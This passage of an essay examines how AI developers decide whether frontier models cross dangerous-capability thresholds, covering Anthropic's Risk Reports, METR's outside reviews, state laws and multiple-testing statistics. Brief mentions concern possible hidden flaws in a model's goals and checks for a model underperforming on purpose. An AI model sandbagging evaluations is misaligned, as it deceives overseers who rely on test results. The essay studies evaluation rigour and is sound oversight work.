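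Anthropic came to its view through experience. In a February post about the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that fixed capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and that the science of evaluation could not give decisive answers. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time it finished. For such a model, a clearance test would show only that it had not been cleared, and the developer would still have to decide how dangerous it was.

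METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, met the same limit in June, when it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It still concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task and partly because its results fit the existing trend. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and there is no agreed way to convert an interview into a p-value.

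Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines such evidence in words. It claims, for example, that a severe, pervasive and undetected flaw in a model's goals is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and direct testing each support "unlikely", while experiments with deliberately adversarial training and a review of the actual training process each support "somewhat unlikely". Four moderately reassuring findings can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they do not share a blind spot. Readers cannot tell from the wording how much Anthropic allowed for that possibility. Dependence between pieces of evidence is still a problem when no p-values are used.

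The best example of false precision is Anthropic's AI-research threshold, one of the few that contain a number. Anthropic counts it as crossed if AI progress doubles its earlier rate and automation is a plausible reason, a definition it revised in April and again in July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's attempt to measure the speed-up. In METR's main analysis, a composite benchmark score rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. A certificate that used only the first interval would have left out the uncertainty about task difficulty.

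That is a good reason not to treat 5 percent as the chance that a model is dangerous, but it hardly justifies leaving out the calculation. A developer can report the result of a clearance test and list the other doubts next to it, so that the reader at least knows how large one of those doubts is.

### Verdicts that outsiders cannot check

Critics object that developers often publish high scores and then declare a model safe without explaining how the scores support that conclusion. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology evaluations and did well on the fourth. It concluded that the model was only "on the cusp" of the High level, but did not explain what result would have changed that conclusion. Its Deep Research agent solved 70 percent of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI argued that its models were safe because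 they did not solve such challenges often enough, but it didn't say what success rate would be too high. Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical and biological capabilities and published its scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

A developer with this much discretion can also change which tests count. In reporting on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that one biology evaluation was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. It later reported that its Claude 4 models fell below the threshold on the same evaluation, but it did not repeat the warning. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a reader of the report could not know it.

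Outsiders can calculate how often a rule would clear a dangerous model only if the rule is fixed before the developer sees the results. If the developer decides afterward which evidence matters most, they can't calculate this, just as they can't trust an alpha chosen afterward. In the earlier biology example, the freedom to rely on any one of four tests raised the chance of a false clearance to 18.5 percent. When the evidence also includes surveys, trends and interviews, nobody can count the ways to reach a favorable verdict.

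The August Risk Report shows how much room this leaves for judgment. By Brinsa's account, the public version said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A clearance rule would have required evidence that the true figure was below two, and a central estimate just under two is not enough to show that. Mowshowitz, reviewing the same report, complains that at several points Anthropic concedes versions of his objections and then leaves its conclusions unchanged.

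Developers could answer much of this criticism without a certificate by stating before testing which results would count as crossing a threshold, which evidence could override those results, and who would decide. AISI's template partly does this, because it requires the developer to write down why each evaluation supports the claim.

### Published reports and outside review

Defenders of judgment reply that publication and outside review act as a check on it. Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to discuss noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the last one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how this led Anthropic in August to disclose that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and to downgrade its own February verdict. A certificate based on test scores would not have revealed the missing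 filters or the downgrade.

Outside reviewers have also found faults that a formal test would miss. METR reviewed the February 2026 report's argument about automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence too weak to establish this. The staff survey was small and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

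The terms of these reviews have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access for its November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, and METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

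Anthropic's policy also requires full outside review only when a Risk Report is both significantly redacted and about a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold for automated AI research. If the company wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, it does not have to commission the review that might catch the mistake. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review even when the policy does not require one, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

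Outside review is a real check, and it covers questions that a test of success rates doesn't cover. But instead of trusting the developer, readers have to trust a reviewer who depends on the developer for access. With a clearance test, a reader who has the number of tasks, the number of successes and the threshold can redo the calculation, although they still have to trust the scores.

### What the laws require

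California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, also combines judgment with disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report that Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design their own ways of managing risk because they hold most of the technical expertise. The law also requires them to disclose the evidence so that government bodies can verify their claims. A large developer must publish a framework that covers how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it chooses the thresholds and tests itself. The law sets no error rate, confidence level or minimum number of tasks.

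New York and Illinois have followed California's approach, and neither appears to have added a statistical standard. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

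In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes that federal law go further, with requirements for risk assessment, testing and auditing, along with evaluators who work inside the companies (Amodei, 2026). Audits could make a statistical rule enforceable even if no legislature writes one. An auditor could check whether a developer had followed a published framework that limited false clearances to 5 percent and named the tests in advance, but would have to judge the strength of the developer's argument if the framework promised only a strong one.

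## How much power is lost, in numbers

Correcting for multiple tests reduces power, so a battery of alarm tests misses more dangerous domains and a battery of clearance tests clears fewer safe ones. The loss depends mostly on whether the developer needs one rejection or all of them.

### One test at stricter levels

The reference case throughout is a single one-sided test with 80 percent power at an alpha of 0.05. Its statistic follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The test rejects when the statistic exceeds 1.645. For this to happen 80 percent of the time, the statistic's mean must be 0.842 higher, at 2.487.

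Hommel's procedure compares each p-value with alpha/h, where h is the size of the largest joint hypothesis that the Simes test fails to reject. If z is the cut-off that corresponds to alpha/h, the power is

Φ(2.487 − z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| h | Level | Cut-off z | Power | Sample that restores 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.645 | 0.80 | 1.0 times |
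| 2 | 0.025 | 1.960 | 0.70 | 1.3 times |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2.326 | 0.56 | 1.6 times |
| 10 | 0.005 | 2.576 | 0.46 | 1.9 times |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 2.807 | 0.37 | 2.2 times |

Up to about h = 16, each doubling of h lowers power by roughly ten percentage points. The sample sizes in the last column grow more slowly than h. The mean of the statistic rises with the square root of the number of tasks, so the number of tasks must be multiplied by ((z + 0.842)/2.487)². A developer that doubles its tasks recovers nearly all the power that any single test loses to the correction for a battery of 20.

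### One dangerous domain among ten

Bonferroni's procedure always uses the row for the full number of tests, while the row for Hommel's depends on the results in the other domains. Suppose a battery has ten domains and the only doubtful result is in biology.

The power to detect danger in biology falls as more of the other nine domains show no clear danger. If the other nine alarm p-values are practically zero, the Simes test rejects every joint hypothesis that includes any of those domains. Only "safe in biology" remains, and the procedure tests it at the full 0.05, so the correction does not reduce power. If the model is so far below the other nine thresholds that their p-values are close to 1, those results add no evidence of danger to any joint hypothesis. Biology then needs a p-value of 0.005, exactly as under Bonferroni, and the power is 0.46. With five obviously dangerous domains and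 four obviously safe ones, biology needs 0.01 and the power is 0.56.

The loss of power is large when a model is dangerous in exactly one domain, which is the case a safety team would worry about most. The chance of missing that danger rises from 20 percent without a correction to about 54 percent with one. Hommel's procedure gets its advantage over Bonferroni's by pooling evidence across domains, but here only one domain has evidence to contribute. If the model is exactly at the edge of safety in the other nine, an occasional low p-value among them raises power by well under one percentage point.

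The loss of power is similar for success counts. In the earlier example of ten evaluations with 50 tasks each, a model with a true success rate of 15 percent in one domain, three times the threshold, sets off the uncorrected alarm 78 percent of the time and the Bonferroni-corrected alarm 48 percent of the time. For a model at twice the threshold, the correction lowers the chance of an alarm from 38 percent to 12 percent.

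The loss shrinks quickly when a second domain is also dangerous. In a battery of two dangerous domains, each with an independent reference test, Bonferroni's procedure flags a given domain 70 percent of the time, Holm's 77 percent and Hommel's 78 percent. Hommel's recovers four-fifths of the power that Bonferroni's loses, even though neither danger is obvious.

These figures all describe *individual power*, the chance of detecting the danger in one given domain. Hunter, Miratrix and Porter (2023), in *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)*, distinguish it from *minimal power*, the chance of at least one detection, and *complete power*, the chance of detecting every effect. Minimal power is the relevant measure if any alarm halts the release. With ten independent reference tests and Bonferroni's correction, minimal power, counting only correct alarms, is 46 percent if one domain is dangerous,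 71 percent if two are, and 96 percent if five are. A developer that expects several dangers to occur together therefore has less reason to worry about a strict correction.

Hunter and colleagues also warn that researchers planning a study around a stepwise method such as Holm's tend to assume every effect they test for is real, since that is why they are testing for it. If only some are, the method corrects more heavily than planned, and the power to find the real ones can drop substantially. The same is true of Hommel's procedure, whose best-case power depends on the other domains being dangerous too.

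### What happens as the battery grows

In theory, the power of Hommel's procedure can fall to zero as the number of tests grows. Dey (2022), in *On Asymptotic Behaviors of Stepwise Multiple Testing Procedures*, studies this limit for normally distributed tests. If the tests are independent and every null hypothesis is true, Hommel's procedure ends up identical to Bonferroni's, with a familywise error rate of 1 − e^(−alpha), or 4.9 percent at an alpha of 0.05. If the tests instead share a positive correlation, however small, and no effect is larger than some fixed size, the chance that Hommel's procedure detects any danger at all falls to zero. The same is true of Holm's and Hochberg's procedures.

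This happens because each correlated statistic is the sum of a part common to all the tests and a part of its own, and only the individual parts spread out as tests are added. The largest statistic therefore grows more slowly than Bonferroni's cut-off, which allows for independent tests, and eventually cannot reach it, so the procedure corrects for false positives that hardly ever happen.

Twenty evaluations are far from infinitely many, though. Even with independent tests, a single danger in the reference case still has a 21 percent chance of being detected among 100 domains and an 8 percent chance among 1,000. For ten tests with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, a developer that knew the correlation could raise the significance level for each test from 0.005 to about 0.007 and still cap the familywise error rate at 5 percent. That would increase the power from 46 to about 51 percent,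 a useful gain but still far below the original 80 percent.

### Ten clearances at once

The all-pass certificate needs no correction to alpha, so one might expect it to be cheap. It is in fact the most demanding case, because the model has to clear every domain. *All-pass power* is the probability that a model below every threshold clears them all, and it corresponds to complete power. For ten independent reference tests it is

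0.80^10 = 0.107.

A model that is comfortably safe in all ten domains, by the standard each test was designed for, would fail to get the certificate about nine times out of ten. Schultzberg and colleagues give the same figure for ten guardrail metrics at Spotify, and say that, as far as they knew, the literature on online experiments had never discussed correcting for this loss of power.

A larger sample restores the lost power. To reach 80 percent all-pass power with m independent tests, each test needs a power of 0.8^(1/m), which is 97.8 percent for ten tests.

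| Domains | All-pass power with reference tests | Sample for 80% all-pass power, full alpha | Same, with Bonferroni's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 5 | 33% | 1.8 times | 2.6 times |
| 10 | 11% | 2.2 times | 3.4 times |
| 20 | 1% | 2.5 times | 4.2 times |

The full-alpha column applies to both the intersection-union test and Hommel's procedure, since they issue the certificate under the same condition. In a battery of ten, Bonferroni's correction would require half again as many tasks without adding any protection the certificate needs. If a developer applied it without enlarging the sample, the all-pass power would be about 0.05 percent. Holm's procedure is closely related to Bonferroni's, but with 2.2 times the reference sample it certifies a safe model about 78 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Hommel's. It loses so little power because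 only the smallest p-values have to meet its strictest thresholds.

Multiplying the number of tasks by 2.2 is feasible for multiple-choice questions. For an evaluation like OpenAI's set of 41 bugs from its own research, it would mean finding and preparing nearly 50 more. The developer could get the same all-pass power from the original sample by raising alpha to about 0.32, but that would allow a false certificate almost one time in three. It could also reserve the certificate for safer models. In the reference case, a model about 47 percent further below every threshold would get the certificate 80 percent of the time with no extra tasks.

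The calculation so far assumes independent tests. Positive dependence raises all-pass power, because a model that benefits from chance on one test then tends to benefit on the others. If every pair of the ten test statistics has a correlation of 0.5, all-pass power rises from 11 to about 38 percent. At a correlation of 0.8 it is about 57 percent, and if the tests always agree it reaches 80 percent, the power of a single test.

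A developer that does not know the correlation between tests can still plan safely by dividing the permitted chance of failure equally among them, as Schultzberg and colleagues do. With ten tests and a joint power target of 80 percent, the permitted chance of failure is 20 percent, so each test gets 2 percent and needs 98 percent power. Like Bonferroni's correction, this method works under any dependence between the tests. It requires only slightly more data than assuming independence, since the sample grows by a factor of 2.21 instead of 2.16.

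Equal division is rarely the best use of tasks, however. *Sample Size Estimation using a Latent Variable Model* (McMenamin, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) gives sample-size formulas for drug trials that must succeed on several outcomes of different kinds, accounting for the correlation between them. In its four-outcome example, based on a trial called MUSE, success on all four required a larger sample than success on the outcome with the smallest effect, so the weakest outcome sets a minimum sample size. Likewise, if nine domains have 99.9 percent power and the tenth has 80, all-pass power is 79 percent, and nearly all of the shortfall comes from the tenth domain. Extra tasks should go to the domains where the model is closest to the threshold.

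Additional requirements also reduce power. A developer might refuse to issue the certificate if any of several validity checks fails, such as a check for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose. Each check has some chance of a false positive, and Schultzberg and colleagues derive a correction for this. If the checks have a combined false-positive rate of 5 percent, each of the ten clearance tests needs about 98.4 percent power, and the sample has to be 2.3 times the reference size instead of 2.2. If the combined rate reached 20 percent, their method could no longer guarantee 80 percent all-pass power at any sample size.

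### Domains cleared when the certificate fails

The developer may also care about how many domains it can clear separately. The fixed-sequence method does not reduce the all-pass power, but it stops at the first failure. With ten independent reference tests on a safe model, it therefore clears only 3.6 domains on average. It clears the first domain 80 percent of the time and the last only 11 percent. Bonferroni's procedure would clear 4.6 domains on average, although it would almost never clear all ten.

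With 2.2 times the sample, the order reverses, and the fixed sequence clears 8.9 domains on average, compared with 8.6 for Bonferroni's procedure. A developer whose sample is large enough for a realistic chance at the certificate can therefore use the fixed sequence without clearing fewer domains on average. A developer with a smaller sample might prefer to use Bonferroni's procedure and not seek the certificate.

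### An exact case with a threshold of 1 percent

The normal approximation is poor when successes are rare, as they should be in a domain where the model is safe. Suppose each of ten domains has a threshold of 1 percent and the model's true success rate is 0.1 percent in all of them, a tenth of the threshold.

As calculated earlier, the smallest evaluation that can clear such a domain has 299 tasks, and the model must fail every one. A model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent in each domain will fail all 299 tasks in a given domain 74 percent of the time. It will clear all ten domains only 5 percent of the time.

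Testing each domain at the stricter level of alpha/10 makes this worse. Clearing a domain then takes 528 tasks with no successes, and each additional task is another chance for a success that blocks clearance. The model clears a given domain 59 percent of the time and all ten about 0.5 percent of the time. Compared with testing at alpha, the developer runs 77 percent more tasks and has one-tenth the chance of clearing all ten domains.

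The way out is to allow a few successes and run enough tasks to justify them.

| Successes allowed | Tasks per domain | Tasks in all ten | Clears one domain | Clears all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,990 | 74% | 5% |
| up to 1 | 473 | 4,730 | 92% | 42% |
| up to 2 | 628 | 6,280 | 97% | 77% |
| up to 3 | 773 | 7,730 | 99% | 92% |

In every row, the chance of a false certificate is at most 5 percent. Going from 299 to 773 tasks per domain takes 2.6 times as much work and makes a pass nearly certain, where refusal was nearly certain before. With Bonferroni's correction, a comparable chance of clearing all ten domains takes roughly 1,250 tasks per domain, with up to 4 successes allowed.

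These odds depend heavily on how far the model's true rate is below the threshold. If the true rate is 0.3 percent instead of 0.1, the 773-task evaluation clears a single domain 80 percent of the time and all ten only 10 percent of the time, almost exactly as in the reference case. The number of tasks needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the threshold, so ruling out very rare capabilities this way quickly becomes impractical.

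Whole-number counts cause a further loss of power. Ristl, Xi and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal exact tests for multiple binary endpoints*, point out that exact tests on such data usually have error rates below the permitted level, and that a Bonferroni correction can make them more conservative still. For example, the earlier alarm test with 50 tasks has a real false-alarm chance of 3.8 percent at the 0.05 level and 0.32 percent at the 0.005 level. It leaves unused about a quarter of the permitted error rate in the first case and about a third in the second.

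For trials that compare two groups of patients, Ristl and colleagues search by computer for the best set of outcomes at which to reject each joint hypothesis, then use those tests in a closed procedure. They also describe an older, simpler improvement that a developer could adopt at once. A test that can never reach significance, whatever the data, cannot produce a false positive, so the correction can leave it out. For example, an evaluation of 12 tasks with a threshold of 5 percent has a clearance p-value of at least 0.54, so it can never clear. If four of ten evaluations are that small, the developer needs to correct for only six, and the power of a reference test rises from 46 to 54 percent. This helps only with the list of cleared domains, because the all-pass certificate cannot be issued if any test can never clear.

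### Published comparisons

Simulations on AI evaluation data suggest that sample size matters more than the choice between the standard corrections. The largest comparison is in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, the September 2026 paper that introduced the Python package evalstats. It simulates 3, 5, 10 or 20 models answering the same questions, tests every pair for a difference, and counts how often the best model differs significantly from every other. This measure resembles all-pass power because a single missed difference counts as a failure. The table shows the percentage for seven of the methods. The first three columns use artificial data, and the last uses real benchmark results for 3 or 5 models.

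| Correction | Pass/fail scores | Continuous scores | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Real pass/fail scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 21.0 | 39.3 | 38.2 | 12.0 |
| Holm | 21.9 | 40.5 | 39.4 | 13.4 |
| Hochberg | 22.0 | 40.6 | 39.5 | 13.5 |
| Shaffer | 22.8 | 41.6 | 40.5 | 15.1 |
| Romano–Wolf | 22.8 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 14.3 |
| Westfall–Young | 22.9 | 41.6 | 40.6 | 14.4 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 26.0 | 45.5 | 44.4 | 15.3 |

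The paper's simulations did not include Hommel's procedure. Hommel's procedure would have had at least as much power as Hochberg's, but the results don't show how much more. Hochberg's power exceeds Holm's by a tenth of a percentage point in every column. The paper gives no figures for uncorrected tests, so its results can be used to compare the corrections but not to calculate the total power lost by correcting. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule has the most power because it controls the false discovery rate, a weaker guarantee than controlling the familywise error rate.

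Some of these gains would not carry over to a battery of dangerous-capability tests. Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by using the logical connections between pairwise comparisons. A model's safety in biology implies nothing about its safety in cybersecurity, so the procedure would have few or no such connections to use.

The Westfall–Young and Romano–Wolf methods resample the data to estimate how the tests are related, so they don't have to treat the tests' errors as independent. In the simulations with continuous scores, Bonferroni's correction became more conservative as the number of models grew. Its familywise error rate fell from 4.2 percent with 3 models to 2.3 percent with 20 models (190 comparisons), while the Westfall–Young method's rate stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 percent. Yet the Westfall–Young method's advantage in power over Bonferroni's was only about two percentage points.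 Dey's limit of zero power seems a distant concern, at least for batteries of the present size.

Resampling can also produce too many false positives when passes or failures are rare. The paper recommends the Romano–Wolf method for 30 or more questions, except for pass/fail data in which any model has fewer than five results of the rarer kind. On real benchmark data with ten questions, the method's familywise error rate was 7.8 percent. A safe model in a clearance test will usually have fewer than five successes, so the exception would cover most of the battery.

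Hunter and colleagues offer an R package, also called PUMP, for planning a particular study. It draws test statistics at random from an assumed joint distribution, converts them to p-values, applies the chosen correction, and counts how often each kind of detection occurs. For complete power it skips the correction, for the same reason that the all-pass certificate needs none. The package covers Bonferroni's, Holm's and the Benjamini–Hochberg methods and two versions of Westfall–Young, but not Hochberg's or Hommel's. It was built for trials in schools and similar settings, so a developer would have to replace its model of students and classrooms with one of tasks and success rates. Adding Hommel's procedure would be easier, since the standard R function that PUMP uses for three of its corrections already includes it.

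## When dependence between tests breaks the error guarantee

Hommel's procedure is slightly more powerful than Holm's because it uses the Simes test, which can err more often than alpha when the tests depend on one another in certain ways. Bonferroni's and Holm's procedures keep their error guarantee under any dependence, because they rely only on the fact that the chance of at least one error never exceeds the sum of the separate chances.

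This argument does not cover the extra ways in which the Simes test can reject. Hochberg's and Hommel's procedures therefore need the *Simes inequality* to hold for the domains where the model is safe. This means that the Simes test rejects the joint hypothesis for those domains with probability at most alpha. The condition depends only on the p-values of true null hypotheses, and the all-pass certificate does not need it.

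### Two tests

With two tests at the 0.05 level, the Simes test rejects if either p-value is at or below 0.025, or if both are at or below 0.05. Suppose that the model is at the edge of safety in both domains and that each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The error rate is then

0.05 − P(both at or below 0.025) + P(both between 0.025 and 0.05).

The first two terms give the chance that at least one p-value is at or below 0.025, and the last adds the chance that only the Simes test rejects. The error rate stays at or below 5 percent if the p-values are at least as likely to both be at or below 0.025 as to both fall between 0.025 and 0.05.

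For independent tests, each of these probabilities is 0.025 squared, or 0.0625 percent. For identical tests, each is 2.5 percent. They cancel in both cases, so the error rate is exactly 5 percent. For one-sided normal tests with a correlation of 0.5, both p-values fall in the lower half about 0.46 percent of the time and in the upper half about 0.21 percent of the time, which gives an error rate of 4.7 percent. In the earlier contrived example of two clearance tests, the p-values never both fell in the lower half but both fell in the upper half 2.5 percent of the time, so the error rate was 7.5 percent.

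### Positive dependence

The usual condition for any number of tests is *positive regression dependence on a subset*, or PRDS. Write p for the whole list of p-values and p_i for the i-th. A set A of possible lists is *increasing* if raising any p-value in a list that belongs to A gives another list in A. For instance, the lists in which the cybersecurity and chemistry p-values both exceed 0.2 form an increasing set. The p-values are PRDS if, for every true null hypothesis i and every increasing set A,

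P(p ∈ A | p_i ≤ x) never decreases as x increases.

When one true-null p-value is larger, the others must not tend to be smaller. The "subset" in the name is the set of true null hypotheses, and Hommel's procedure only needs the condition to hold among their p-values.

Sarkar (2008) recounts how statisticians arrived at this condition in *On the Simes inequality and its generalization*. In 1986, Simes proved his inequality only for independent tests, but he checked some positively dependent cases numerically and conjectured that the error rate stays at or below alpha under positive dependence. Sarkar proved this in 1998 for a class of distributions with a strong form of positive dependence. In 2001, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg rule controls the false discovery rate under PRDS. The Simes inequality is the special case of their result in which every null hypothesis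 is true.

*Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) includes a short proof that shows why positive dependence helps. For m true null hypotheses, let R be the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × alpha/m. When the Simes test rejects, each of the R smallest p-values gets a share of 1/R. These shares add up to 1, so the error rate is the sum of the m expected shares.

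For independent tests, each expected share is alpha/m. If test i's p-value is replaced with zero, the resulting count, R_i, depends only on the other tests. Test i gets a share only if its real p-value is at or below R_i × alpha/m, which has probability R_i × alpha/m, and the share is then 1/R_i. The expected share is therefore alpha/m for every value of R_i, and the m expected shares add up to alpha.

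Under PRDS, when test i has a small p-value, the others tend to be small too. R is then larger and the share of test i smaller. More exactly, the expected share is at most

(alpha/m) × [P(R = 1 | p_i ≤ alpha/m) + P(R = 2 | p_i ≤ 2 × alpha/m) + … + P(R = m | p_i ≤ alpha)].

Under PRDS, the sum in brackets is at most 1. R is at least as likely to exceed r given p_i ≤ r × alpha/m as given the looser condition p_i ≤ (r + 1) × alpha/m. The r-th term is therefore at most P(R ≥ r | p_i ≤ r × alpha/m) − P(R ≥ r + 1 | p_i ≤ (r + 1) × alpha/m). Adding these differences cancels everything except the first probability, which is 1.

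The Simes test's error rate for identical tests can be found without this argument. If all the p-values are equal, the most lenient comparison is the last one, with alpha itself, so the Simes test rejects exactly when the shared p-value is at or below alpha. With ten identical p-values and an alpha of 0.05, Bonferroni's test would reject only at or below 0.005, so its error rate would be a tenth of the permitted rate. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, prove that among methods that compare each sorted p-value with a fixed multiple of a common level, only the Simes test and rescaled versions of it have the same error rate whether the tests are independent or identical.

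The most useful case in practice is one-sided normal tests with no negative correlations, which are always PRDS. Sarkar explains that learning that one test statistic is higher never lowers the expected values of the others. He shows that the Simes inequality also holds at the usual levels when the tester divides all the statistics by the same estimated standard deviation, as in some t-tests. Trials that compare several treatments with one control group are a standard example. If the control patients happen to do badly, every treatment looks better. *Valid test for multi-arm trials with generalized linear models under covariate-adaptive randomization* (2026) uses Simes-type procedures for such trials, citing their validity under positive dependence.

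When scores in a battery tend to err in the same direction, the p-values of the alarm tests are positively related to one another, and so are those of the clearance tests. But an alarm test in one domain is negatively related to a clearance test in another, because scores that are too high by chance trigger the alarm and prevent the clearance. A developer that runs both kinds of test should therefore apply Hommel's procedure to each kind separately.

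### The worst case under any dependence

Without any assumption about dependence, the error rate of the Simes test can be as high as alpha multiplied by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

Hommel established this maximum in 1983. For ten tests the factor is 2.93, so a nominal 5 percent can become 14.6 percent.

We can construct the worst case for ten tests by dividing the range from 0 to 0.05 into ten equal intervals. Each p-value falls into a given interval with probability 0.005, so an interval contains 0.05 p-values on average. The Simes test rejects if, for any k, at least k p-values lie at or below the top of the k-th interval. In the worst case, p-values fall into the k-th interval only in groups of exactly k. To keep the average at 0.05, each group must appear with probability 0.05/k. Every group makes the test reject and no two groups appear together, so the probability of rejection is 0.05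 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or 14.6 percent.

This is the error rate of the Simes test, which can reject a joint hypothesis without flagging any domain. False flags can also occur more than 5 percent of the time. If the groups match Hochberg's thresholds instead, so that, for example, all ten p-values fall together between 0.025 and 0.05 with probability 2.5 percent, Hochberg's procedure falsely flags at least one domain 10.6 percent of the time. Hommel's does so at least as often, because it flags every domain that Hochberg's does.

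A developer could avoid the problem by dividing alpha by the same factor, which for ten tests lowers it from 0.05 to 0.017. Chen and colleagues call this kind of reduction the "price for validity". Hemerik notes that the R package for Hommel's procedure offers a version that makes no assumption about dependence, but it is more conservative.

The adjusted Simes test has less power than Holm's procedure to detect a single danger among ten domains. If the model is far below the other nine thresholds, the reference test has 46 percent power with Holm's procedure and 33 percent with the adjusted Simes test. The adjusted test does better when many results are moderately suspicious. If all ten p-values are 0.015, it flags every domain, while Holm's procedure flags none.

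### Negative dependence

The worst case requires p-values to become small in groups of carefully chosen sizes. Negative dependence, where a small p-value in one test makes small p-values in the others less likely, is a milder threat. It can happen in a round-robin tournament, where one player's win is another's loss.

Chi, Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Multiple testing under negative dependence*, prove a much tighter bound for this case. They assume only a weak form of negative dependence, in which the p-values in any group of true nulls are no more likely to all fall at or below a common cut-off than if the tests were independent. At an alpha of 0.05, the error rate of the Simes test is then at most about 0.056 for any number of tests. For any alpha up to 0.1, it is at most 1.26 times alpha.

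The proof adds up the chances of the different ways to reject. For the Simes test to reject at rank k, at least k of the m p-values must be at or below k × alpha/m. There are "m choose k" groups of k tests, and under negative dependence each group is that small with probability at most (k × alpha/m)^k. The chance of rejecting at rank k is therefore at most

(m choose k) × (k × alpha/m)^k.

For k = 1 this is alpha. For k = 2 it is 2 × alpha² × (m − 1)/m, which is less than 2 × alpha², and for k = 3 it is less than 4.5 × alpha³. A larger battery has more groups of each size, but the cut-offs shrink to match, so every term has a ceiling that does not depend on m. At the usual levels these ceilings fall quickly as k grows, because each step multiplies by another factor of alpha. The harmonic sum keeps growing with m because, without a limit on how likely several p-values are to be small together,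 the term for rank k can be as large as alpha/k.

The table gives the highest possible error rate under any dependence and the upper bound under negative dependence, both at an alpha of 0.05.

| Tests | Any dependence | Negative dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 5.25% |
| 10 | 14.6% | 5.49% |
| 20 | 18.0% | 5.53% |
| 100 | 25.9% | 5.56% |

The actual excess over 5 percent may be even smaller. For two negatively correlated normal tests, Hochberg and Rom found an error rate of about 5.01 percent. A developer that wants a strict 5 percent guarantee under negative dependence can run the Simes test at the 4.54 percent level, a far smaller reduction than is needed to cover every form of dependence.

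### Correlations of both signs

Some tests in a battery may be positively correlated while others are negatively correlated, a case that neither PRDS nor the bound for negative dependence covers. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (Wei, 2026) proves a bound for normally distributed test statistics with any mixture of correlations. For one-sided tests, the error rate of the Simes test is at most 2e (about 5.4) times alpha, regardless of the number of tests. The harmonic factor is smaller than 2e for up to 128 tests, so Wei's bound does not improve the guarantee for a battery of ten or twenty.

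For two-sided tests, Wei proves a factor of e, about 2.7, which is lower than the harmonic factor for nine or more tests. A long-standing conjecture is that the factor for two-sided normal tests is 1, so the Simes inequality always holds for them. In November, Zhang (2026), in *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests*, proved this for three tests at the 0.05 level, whatever their covariance. The proof handles cases near equality analytically and the rest with a finite set of computer-checked bounds. Zhang also proves that for any fixed number of tests, the inequality holds under every covariance once alpha is small enough. The general case is still open, and because this second proof gives no threshold for alpha, it isn't known whether 0.05 is small enough for four tests.

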